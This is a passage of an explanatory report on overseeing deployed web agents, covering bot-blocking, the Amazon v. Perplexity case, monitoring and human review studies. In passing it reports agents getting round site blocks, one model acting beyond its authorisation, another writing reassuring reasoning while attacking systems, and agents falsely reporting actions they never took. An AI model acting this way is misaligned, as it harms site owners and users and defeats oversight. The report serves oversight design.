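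The decisive error is hard to find partly because it may come long before anything looks wrong. Suppose the wholesaler sells paint in boxes of ten, and at step 9 the model wrongly records that the price is "per tin". At step 26 it enters a quantity of 40, and the shop gets 400 tins. Someone who works back from the bad order to the last suspicious action will stop at step 26, although that step follows correctly from the note. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends attributing a failure to the first upstream error that the trace can support, which here is the note.

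The vendor can test this diagnosis the way Anthropic tested its own, by rerunning the agent from step 9 with the note corrected. If the agent orders 40 tins in ten reruns with the corrected note and 400 in ten with the original, the note is very probably the cause. The reruns need a stored copy of everything the model had received up to step 9, and a test copy of the site, because on the live site the agent could place more orders. The test copy may not respond exactly as the original site did, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges in its own reruns. The method is also slow, and it can only test an explanation that someone has already thought of.

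### What reasoning text is still good for

Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post that reasoning text "may be highly informative" despite being unfaithful. Their argument is convincing because reasoning text can leave out some causes of an action and still reveal a plan, a misreading or a doubt that the action alone would not show. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better overall than monitors that saw only actions, and they generally did better the more reasoning the model wrote.

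Actions alone often expose obvious damage, as OpenAI also notes, but they rarely show whether the agent made a deliberate choice or a mistake. A click on gloss paint looks the same whether the model misread the list, failed to find matt or followed a badge. If the reasoning text reads "matt not found, taking gloss instead", the owner knows which screenshot to open and can check within a minute whether matt was on the page.

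Reasoning text is therefore a good way to find runs worth investigating. An alarming sentence justifies a closer look, as in the incident with Anthropic's research model, but runs with reassuring text still need checking, since Mythos 5 wrote reassuring text for hours while it attacked real systems. The vendor can also group failed runs by what the model wrote to find recurring misreadings, provided it checks a few runs in each group against the pages.

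A logged reason, even a plausible and consistent one, doesn't prove why the agent made a choice, because the model may have written it to fit a choice it had already made. If the reason matters, for example because the shop and its vendor disagree about who should pay for the paint, someone has to rerun the decision with that reason removed and check whether the agent still makes the same choice.

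The agent's entries in the decision log also cannot prove that it had permission. Opus 4.7 cited its participation in the exercise as its authorisation, although nobody had authorised it to touch the real company. If the shop's agent writes "the owner would want me to exceed the cap tonight", that is not evidence that the owner agreed. To show what the agent was allowed to buy, the shop needs its own dated copy of the instructions, the spending cap and any approvals, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

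## Websites that refuse or block agents

Even if the shop can prove what it allowed the agent to buy, the wholesaler decides who may use its website. An agent blocked at 2 a.m. may see only an error page, which could also mean that the site has broken down. The agent can wait and retry after a breakdown, but if it gets around a block, the shop could lose its trade account.

### Telling a fault from a refusal

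A refusal is a decision, made by a person or automatically, not to give a particular visitor something the site would normally provide. It differs from a fault, in which the site fails to deliver it.

| What the agent meets | What it indicates about permission |
|---|---|
| Server error (500) or timeout | Usually nothing, because the site failed to respond properly |
| Too many requests (429) | The visitor may normally use the page but has to slow down |
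| Access denied (403) | The site refuses this request, perhaps because of the account, the country, the network or signs of automation |
| CAPTCHA | The site wants a person and has not agreed to let software continue |
| Bot-detection page | The site's software suspects automation and refuses entry, possibly by mistake |
| Entry in robots.txt | The owner asks automated visitors to stay out |
| Login wall | Only account holders may enter, and a password does not settle whether they may send an agent |
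| Terms of service | The contract may forbid automation even though every page loads |

Bot detection software uses a browser's properties and behaviour to estimate whether a visitor is a person. Many site owners get it from the company that delivers their pages, such as Cloudflare, which 22.7% of websites used in May 2026, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026).

Robots.txt is a file in which a site's owner asks automated visitors, by name or all at once, to avoid certain pages, but it doesn't block them. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 555 merchants' websites and found that 63 answered the request for robots.txt itself with an "access denied" or "too many requests" response. Oddly, the robots.txt standard lets crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, treat such a file as unavailable and carry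 on. An agent about to spend money should be more cautious and ask its operator whether to continue.

Some refusals look like server errors. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) found 110 sites on the content delivery network Akamai that blocked an automated browser. At 103 of them, the error page contained no trace of a known bot-detection product, so the researchers could not easily tell it from a genuine server error.

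When a single error is ambiguous, a pattern across many runs can help explain it. TinyFish gives the example of 15 failures in 1,000 simultaneous sessions, which may be unrelated or may all come from new bot detection on one site. The shop has only its own run, but the owner can open the site herself in the morning. If it works for her and still fails for the agent, the wholesaler is probably refusing the agent or the network it connects from.

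### Blocks that look like success

When a site openly refuses an agent, the trace records a status code and a message. A site can also return HTTP 200, the code for success, with a CAPTCHA, an empty list of results or a page that never finishes loading. The software used in a survey by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues at first classified a CAPTCHA page and a waiting-room page as readable because both returned HTTP 200. A later audit corrected 14 of 1,110 home-page results.

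Altered content is even harder to find, because a trace contains only the version the agent received. Suppose the wholesaler's site charges suspected bots $34 for a tin of white paint and everyone else $29. The screenshot, the page code and the network traffic would all show $34. Someone would have to look up the same product at the same time in an ordinary browser, with the same account, to discover the difference.

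Even a confirmed difference does not prove that the site singles out bots, since prices and terms also vary with location, date and stock. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent requests from Canada for an imagined buyer in New York, and 30 of 330 online shops quoted prices in Canadian dollars or pounds. A hotel in the same study stated a mandatory nightly fee for its default dates but not for the dates the researchers wanted. It is unclear how often sites give bots different prices. Gundelach and colleagues, for example, counted only error responses, so their figures leave out altered pages.

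The shop can catch some of these cases by having the agent look up a control item, such as a screw that the wholesaler always stocks, before relying on a search. If the search for the screw returns nothing, the harness marks the night's other results as unreliable. The owner can also compare the logged prices with the invoice, but only after she has bought the paint.

### How often sites turn automated visitors away

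Three surveys from 2026 give a rough idea of how websites treat automated visitors. Gundelach and colleagues visited popular sites from a German data centre with automated browsers. Sakib, Akram and colleagues, in *Beyond the Landing Page*, compared two AI agents with crawlers that follow fixed rules. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues, whose company published its survey as a pilot, used a simple program and an automated browser, both openly identified as bots.

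| Survey | Visitor | First pages of | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundelach and colleagues | Automated browsers | 10,000 popular sites | 7–15% |
| Sakib and colleagues | AI agents | 1,902 popular sites | 5–8% |
| Sakib and colleagues | Rule-based crawlers | The same 1,902 sites | 6–8% |
| de Valois-Franklin and colleagues | Self-declared program | 555 merchants | 16% |
| de Valois-Franklin and colleagues | Self-declared browser | The same 555 merchants | 20% |

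The rows come from different sites, networks and definitions of a refusal, so the higher figures for self-declared bots do not show that identifying itself makes a bot more likely to be blocked. The denominators also differ. More than a fifth of the addresses in the first survey failed for technical reasons, and among the sites that answered, the refusal rate was roughly 9% to 20%. Gundelach and colleagues attribute 82% of the blocked sites to bot detection. The other 18% refused every browser that reached them, perhaps because of country restrictions or badly configured servers.

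Access varies widely by type of site. Both self-declared visitors failed to read the home page at 8% of sports and venue sites, 29% of retail sites and 43% of travel sites, though the travel figure comes from only 35 sites. Blocking also varies by content delivery network. Gundelach and colleagues were blocked in at least one browser set-up on 37% of sites on Cloudflare's network, compared with 5% on Google's.

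Websites sometimes deny access to people as well as agents. On first pages that both had visited, Sakib and colleagues recorded denials for 3.0% of the people's visits and 3.5% of the agents'. On later pages, one standard automated browser was denied much more often than the agents. On sites where it attempted at least six pages, its denial rate rose from 0.2% on the first page to 10.4% on the next five, while the agents' rates did not rise. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to the software that controls the browser, not to whether an AI chooses the pages, so the agents' lower denial rate is not evidence that sites welcome them.

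None of the three surveys involved signing in to an account or going through a checkout. Their rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a wholesaler would block a trade customer's agent, which it might trust more than a stranger or watch more closely. Blocks are also unlikely to fall on a fixed share of nights, because the shop's agent visits the same site every time. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues repeated their visits to the 330 shops a day later, access to the product page had changed at only 13. The shop's block rate will probably stay near zero until the wholesaler changes its rules, and then rise to nearly 100%.

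A page that loads does not prove that the site's owner permits agents either. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven browsing agents against Cloudflare's bot detection, which recognised only one of them. An owner who wants no agents may therefore be serving several without knowing it.

### What agents do after a block

The surveys count refusals but do not show what an agent with a real task does next, and the other evidence is patchy. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports that many AI companies' crawlers follow robots.txt but web agents often do not. Han's agent answered from memory when a CAPTCHA stopped it. A later section examines incidents in which agents at AI laboratories worked around real barriers.

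Cookie banners are a related, milder test because they ask for consent instead of refusing entry. Sakib and colleagues told an agent to dismiss anything that covered the page and recorded its clicks on 445 sites. It explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and rejected them once. The agent consented on a user's behalf to clear the banner, though nobody had specifically asked it to consent. With the same instruction, it might also click "I agree" on a notice that forbids automated orders.

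Vendors can respond to blocks too. TinyFish writes that new bot detection on a site "requires infrastructure adaptation", and treats it as a change in the environment rather than a refusal. Adapting may restore the service quickly, but it also hides a decision from the customer. If the vendor adapts its system overnight, the shop may continue to order without learning that the wholesaler objected, even though the wholesaler can close the shop's account.

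### Signing requests with Web Bot Auth

Site owners have to guess partly because the name a browser or agent gives is plain text that anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth, which the IETF is developing, would let agents identify themselves with cryptography. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the method:

1. The agent's vendor creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
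2. For each request, the vendor's software uses the private key to compute a signature, a code tied to chosen parts of the request. These must include at least the site's name or the full address of the page. The request also contains the address of the public key.
3. The wholesaler's site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks that the signature matches the key and the request. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.
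4. The site then applies its own rules. It may admit the agent, limit its pace or refuse it.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. If the vendor has kept its key safe, the wholesaler can reasonably conclude that the request came from the vendor's system. Someone who intercepted the request might still resend it until the signature expires.

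The signature does not prove that the shop's owner authorised the order. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorised. A thousand shops using one vendor could all send requests with the same identity. And because the signature need not cover the contents of a form, it could be valid whether the order is for 40 tins or 400.

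Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses this gap with signed mandates that tie a person's authorisation to a limited purchase. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues warn that such protocols work only where the merchant has adopted them, and that they do not show whether the basket matched what the person asked for.

Web Bot Auth could still help both sides. The wholesaler could block one misbehaving vendor without blocking all automation, and an honest vendor could build a reputation that others cannot easily claim. But a blocked vendor can set up a new address, and the protocol does not try to prevent this. None of the three surveys tested whether signed requests get through more often.

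The method is also unfinished. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the working group started on 23 October 2025 and planned to submit its authentication method for approval by the end of April 2026. Meunier and Major's text was still a draft on 1 September. They work at Cloudflare and Google, and Cloudflare also sells bot detection.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Websites can use cryptography to identify an agent, but whether a site's owner may exclude it is a legal question. That question first reached a US federal appeals court in Amazon v. Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can sign in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025. It accused Perplexity of covertly accessing private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s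 AI shopping tools*). Amazon also claimed that Perplexity had agreed in 2024 to pause such shopping, then resumed it with its agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that do not look at Amazon's ads. It argued in its appeal that an agent sent to shop on Amazon acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

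Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Engadget explains that Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. A 2016 Ninth Circuit decision in a case between Facebook and Power Ventures seemed to favour Amazon. The court held that a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

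In March 2026 the trial court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, and temporarily barred it from doing so. The order was on hold by early April, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned it because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Amazon's claim under a similar California law was unlikely to succeed for the same reason, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog.

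Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling concerned a temporary ban and was not a final judgment. The August decision had sent the case back to the trial court.

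The shop should be careful about relying on the August decision. In the court's description, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Comet's assistant takes screenshots in the browser on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions in return. The shop's agent might instead run on its vendor's servers and sign in from there while the owner sleeps. A court could then decide that the vendor is accessing the site, much as Power Ventures did. The panel also noted limits to its holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026), and courts elsewhere may disagree with it.

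### The interests on each side

Site owners have good reasons to control automated visitors. Bot detection protects them against scraping and against attackers trying stolen passwords, and an agent that signs in quickly at night can resemble such an attacker. Automation can also use up a site's resources without bringing it customers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that in mid-2025 Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site. The paper presents blocking as a rational response to such imbalances, but the web's current design as the real problem. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. The argument about resources applies less to an agent that places a paid order, although a shop that also sells advertising may still lose income.

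Agent makers answer that customers have a right to choose their tools. A shop does not normally decide which browser its customers use, and a veto over agents could let a large platform favour its own assistant. Perplexity similarly told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The digital rights group EFF, the browser developer Mozilla and others supported Perplexity's appeal in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The court accepted part of this reasoning, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports.

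Both arguments have merit because they concern different permissions. The owner can authorise the agent to spend the shop's money, but she cannot consent on the wholesaler's behalf. But if a wholesaler refuses every agent that identifies itself, vendors have a reason to stop identifying their agents.

### What to log and what to do next

After a refusal, the shop's log should show what the site refused and whether the agent respected it. A full trace already contains the attempted action, the status code and the page. The log also needs:

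- any waiting time the site requested
- the identity the agent presented, including its stated name, signature, account and network
- the robots.txt file and the terms of service as they stood that night
- the harness's classification of the event as a fault, a refusal or unclear
- everything the agent did afterwards for the same task, on any site
- any permission to continue, with the name of the person who gave it

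Monitoring software can use these entries to look for workarounds, meaning other routes the agent took after the site blocked it. If the site denies access at 2:05 and the agent has access at 2:07 without recorded permission, the software should flag the run even if the order is correct. The vendor should also log its own changes so the shop can see when an "adaptation" followed a block.

If a site rate-limits the agent, the agent may pause for the time requested and then continue more slowly, within the usual cap on retries. After an ambiguous error, it should also wait and retry within that cap, then treat the error as a refusal if it persists.

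The agent should ask the owner when it meets a CAPTCHA, a sign-in code or unclear terms. She can then place the order herself or contact the wholesaler. Her approval alone does not allow the agent to bypass a check meant to keep software out.

Whether an agent may use a site's API depends on what the site refused. If a wholesaler does not want automated browsing but offers its customers an API, ordering through the API respects that choice. If the wholesaler rejected a shop's order because the shop had reached its credit limit, sending the same order through the API would bypass that refusal.

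If a site explicitly denies access, shows a bot-detection page or forbids agents in its terms, the agent should stop and report what it did not order. The owner can avoid many of these cases by asking the wholesaler in advance for written permission that states the agent's name, its hours and a contact for problems. An "access denied" page at 2 a.m. is then more likely to be a mistake, and she knows whom to phone before the warehouse packs at six.

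## How people supervise deployed agents: surveys, usage data and user studies

An agent that stops at a CAPTCHA needs someone to read its message, and a monitor's flag helps only if a reviewer opens the run. Surveys and usage data show how people supervise agents. To find out whether that supervision catches mistakes, researchers have to give people runs containing errors the researchers already know about.

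### What developers of deployed agents report

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use, in fields such as banking, technology and corporate services. The study covers agents of all kinds, not just web agents.

Most of these developers limit how much their agents do without a person. In the survey, 68% said their agents run for at most ten steps or so before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams define the sequence of steps in advance. Some restrict what the agent can do. For example, one agent writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. The shop gives its agent more freedom than most of these developers do, since it takes thirty steps and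 spends money while the owner sleeps.

Among respondents, 74% said they evaluate their agents with human review, 52% with an LLM judge and 42% with fixed rules (they could name several). All the interviewed teams that use an LLM judge combine it with human reviewers. The judge rates its confidence in each output, experts review the low-confidence ones, and the team also checks a random sample of the rest.

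These percentages come from few answers, because every survey question was optional. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation, so the margin of error would be about 15 points even in a random sample. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through events at Berkeley, online courses and their own networks. They advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study shows that developers consider short runs and human review necessary, but not how many mistakes these prevent, because it doesn't compare the error rates of closely and loosely supervised agents.

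### Anthropic's usage data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage records rather than self-reports. Part of the data comes from Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in showing that people can safely give the agent more freedom.

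| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have trusted the agent more from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

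A bigger gap for an operator is that the data don't count mistakes that nobody interrupted. An increase from 5% to 9% could mean that users became more alert or that they had more to correct. The data also describe people at their desks. The shop's owner can't interrupt the agent at 2 a.m., so she depends more on it stopping itself. Claude Code stopped itself more often than people interrupted it, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic adds that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

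The other part of the data covers 998,481 actions by customers' own agents. Claude classified 73% of them as involving a person and only 0.8% as irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none.

Even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, many runs could still include one. If one of the shop agent's thirty steps is irreversible, that is only 3% of its actions, but it happens in every run. Anthropic cannot group customers' actions into runs, so its data do not show how many runs include an irreversible step. Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks (67% of actions) than on the simplest ones (87%), although mistakes may be harder to find in complex tasks.

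### Complaints about delegated work

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They looked for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect or want. They excluded general complaints and cases where the agent was unable to do the task, such as failing to solve a programming problem.

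To build a list of categories, one researcher read posts until she had 15 failures from each community. A language model then searched growing samples, up to a tenth of all posts, for kinds of failure missing from the list. The researchers reviewed its suggestions and added six, which made 23 categories. A classifier built on GPT-5.1 applied the list to every post. Two people labelled 95 posts to check the classifier. They found that 95% of its labels were correct on average across categories, but it found only 66% of the failures.

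The classifier extracted 6,623 descriptions of failures from 4,367 posts. These were the most common, along with one that matters for escalation:

| Failure | Share of reported failures | Possible example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | Reloads the order page until morning |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Buys gloss despite "matt only" |
| Departing from the expected course | 11.5% | Skips the agreed price comparison |
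| Reporting actions it did not take | 10.3% | Reports an order it never submitted |
| Using far more resources than needed | 9.1% | Opens every product page to find one screw |
| Acting outside the task | 7.5% | Changes the delivery address |
| Acting without asking first | 4.2% | Accepts an expensive substitute |

Agents misreporting their actions accounted for 10.3% of the complaints. Misrepresentation as a whole, which includes false statements about files, tools and sources, accounted for 17.3%. These figures can't show how often agents misreport their actions per run, because nobody knows how many runs the users had or how many went well.

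Users can also complain about a false report only after they discover it. One user learned later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. Because undiscovered false reports go unposted, this failure may be more common than its share suggests, although people also like to post about striking failures, which raises that share. Most of the larger communities were also about coding, where users can run the result and see whether it works.

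Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. When asked to recall a failure of their own, only 36 described a specific one, and together they named 14 of the 23 kinds. Each participant then read short scenarios for five kinds of failure, and with these prompts participants together recognised all 23 kinds from experience. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). An operator can therefore use the Reddit list to decide which failures to test for, but not to estimate how often each will happen.

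The participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between the two ratings. They rated false reports of actions as both serious and hard to catch. These ratings are the opinions of 14 to 17 people per category, and the survey did not test whether people would miss the failures.

### People checking finished runs

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* using Magentic-UI, a browser agent that displays each step as text with screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

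In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to put a pizza in a restaurant's online basket, which went wrong in only one of nine completed attempts. In that attempt, the participant had added side dishes, and believed the agent's log when it listed three items as added, although the basket contained two. A harder task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent made up an estimate for a child's ticket because it could not find the price. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

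The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others. Each format came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' explanations are more useful, because several who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. This suggests a tidy summary can make a bad run more convincing.

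For the third study, the researchers used an interface that combined the checklist with the full trace and highlighted the relevant evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts of detected errors below are calculated from the paper's reported percentages and averages.

| | Original interface | New interface |
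|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface saved time but did not help participants find more errors. They made two more correct judgments with it because they accepted good answers that had been rejected with the original. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, perhaps because of the green ticks next to requirements listed as met. Those ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. A vendor that builds such a checklist should base the ticks on the website's state instead.

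With only 12 participants, the effects on time and confidence are uncertain. The tasks also involved answering questions rather than placing orders. The shop's owner knows her stock and might spot a wrong quantity faster than these participants spotted a wrong ticket price. But the participants knew their checking was being tested and had a browser to look things up in. The owner may check less carefully at eight in the morning with customers waiting.

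Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues found similar overconfidence with a coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. The faults made a built-in check fail in some tasks but not in others, and the researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions. When the check passed despite a fault, participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

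Time and skill predicted success better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the shop, this would mean that knowing about paint helps a reviewer more than knowing about agents.

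A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. A reviewer who sees hundreds of good runs between two bad ones may also become less careful.

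### Approving actions before they happen

An operator can also ask people to approve actions in advance. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) survey, 70.1% of software practitioners said they paid close attention to permission requests, and 30.8% said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. Experimental results are less encouraging about such attention.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared ordinary approval prompts with rules that participants wrote beforehand to allow a kind of action, forbid it or have the agent ask. The rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than the prompts did. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. A shop owner who writes "ask me about substitutes" has postponed the decision, and may still approve a substitute without paying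 attention.

The wording of an approval prompt contributes to bad approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports belong to both groups. Like the Reddit complaints, these reports don't include a count of approvals that did no harm.

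A better approval prompt describes the result of the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that shows the combined effect of the pending action and earlier ones. People who used it approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than people who saw the same evidence as a log, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals. Instead of "Click 'Place order'?", the shop's prompt might read "This brings tonight's order to 80 tins", which would make a duplicate visible.

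Watching an agent live can help people avoid manipulative page designs, such as pre-selected extras. In 14 of the 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for such designs when they supervised an agent. They did this partly by ending the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the moving page, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

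Vendors try to reduce the number of approval prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code shows 84% fewer when it runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where actions need no approval, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That works for code on a test machine, but an order sent to a wholesaler has effects outside the sandbox. Anthropic also offers a mode in which software decides which actions to approve. Willison considers this better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

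### The argument that monitoring does not scale

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that regulators and safety experts assume a monitoring infrastructure that does not yet exist in mature form. They describe a bank whose agents check new clients' identities, fetch credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that recording every model call and tool call would become impractically expensive, and that the data would still be incomplete because several companies each hold part of it. The shop's data is also split, on a smaller scale, because its vendor holds the traces and the wholesaler holds the orders.

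Detecting failures in real time adds further cost. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that software that checks a model's output for policy violations can raise the cost of running the model by over 20%. People then have to review what the software flags. In cybersecurity, analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in monitoring centres experience burnout.

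Neither figure comes from monitoring web agents. Checking text for forbidden content differs from checking whether an order exists, which may take only a short query to the site and no language model. The burnout figure does not show how many real attacks analysts missed, or how much of the burnout was due to alerts rather than night shifts. The comparison with cybersecurity is still reasonable, because security analysts and people reviewing agents both search for rare problems among many false alarms.

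The article itself includes answers to much of its argument. Anthropic later reduced the extra computation its checks needed from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more demanding one only on what the light check flagged. Network engineers likewise record perhaps one packet of data in 1,000. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor an agent according to the harm it could do, so one that checks loan applications gets more attention than one that summarises meetings.

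Reviewing a small sample of runs can reveal a common fault but will probably miss a single order for 400 tins. Risk tiers are better for catching that order, if the operator puts the run in the right tier. A rule based on the assigned task would treat a price comparison as harmless even if the agent submitted an order by mistake. The earlier rule for keeping traces works better here too, because it sorts runs by whether the agent took a state-changing action.

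Srikumar and Nguyen also answer the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. They argue that restrictions protect only against failures that someone has predicted. This is true, but automatic monitors share some of this weakness because they also look for particular signs of trouble. Human reviewers can notice new problems, but their time is the most expensive part of the system.

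### Which runs a person should read

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study took just under four minutes per answer. At four minutes per run, reviewing 10,000 runs a night would take 667 hours, or 83 people working eight-hour shifts. At the study's detection rate, those reviewers would miss almost half of the errors.

Guidance from AAIF, an industry body for agent software, recommends sending a run to a reviewer if it had effects outside the system, cost a lot, retried repeatedly, changed its permissions or skipped a verification step. The reviewer gets a short summary of the task, actions, changes and checks, and opens the full trace only where something looks wrong. AAIF recommends generating the summary from the trace, not from the model's account. The guidance includes examples from companies that build such tools, but no measurements of how many errors reviewers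 find this way.

Two pieces of this advice need adjusting for web agents. AAIF suggests looking first at runs that failed, ran slowly or were expensive, but a false success may be quick and cheap. It also prefers selected runs to a random sample, which makes sense for finding problems, but measuring a monitor's recall still requires a random sample of unflagged runs. The teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed do better because they also check some confident results.

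Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 runs placed orders, and software checks each order against the website's list. If 40 differences remain unexplained, reviewers can open those 40 runs and another 60 chosen at random. At four minutes each, one person can review all 100 in under seven hours, or one shift. Over a month, the random samples add up to 1,800 runs, enough for a rough estimate of an error rate near 1%.

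This saving depends on having a website's list to compare. Without one, reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms from a monitor that reads traces. Reviewing the 1,300 flags in the earlier example would take 87 hours at four minutes each.

Reviewers' mistakes also reduce the number of failures caught. If the monitor flags a share *r* of the failures and reviewers recognise a share *h* of those it flags, the operator catches

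*r* × *h*

Multiplying a recall of 80% by the third study's detection rate of 13 in 24 gives 43%. The true figure could be higher, because a flag can direct the reviewer to the problem. A flag such as "The report mentions 40 tins, the order list shows none" is much easier to check than a trace of thirty steps. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily recognised faults when a failed check came with a comment that explained them.

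An operator can measure *h* by adding runs with known errors to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The planted runs should include false successes and wrong quantities as well as crashes, and reviewers should not be able to tell they are tests. If they catch only half, the operator can give them more time or better evidence, or lower the spending cap until they improve.

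## Incident reports: what the records revealed and how late

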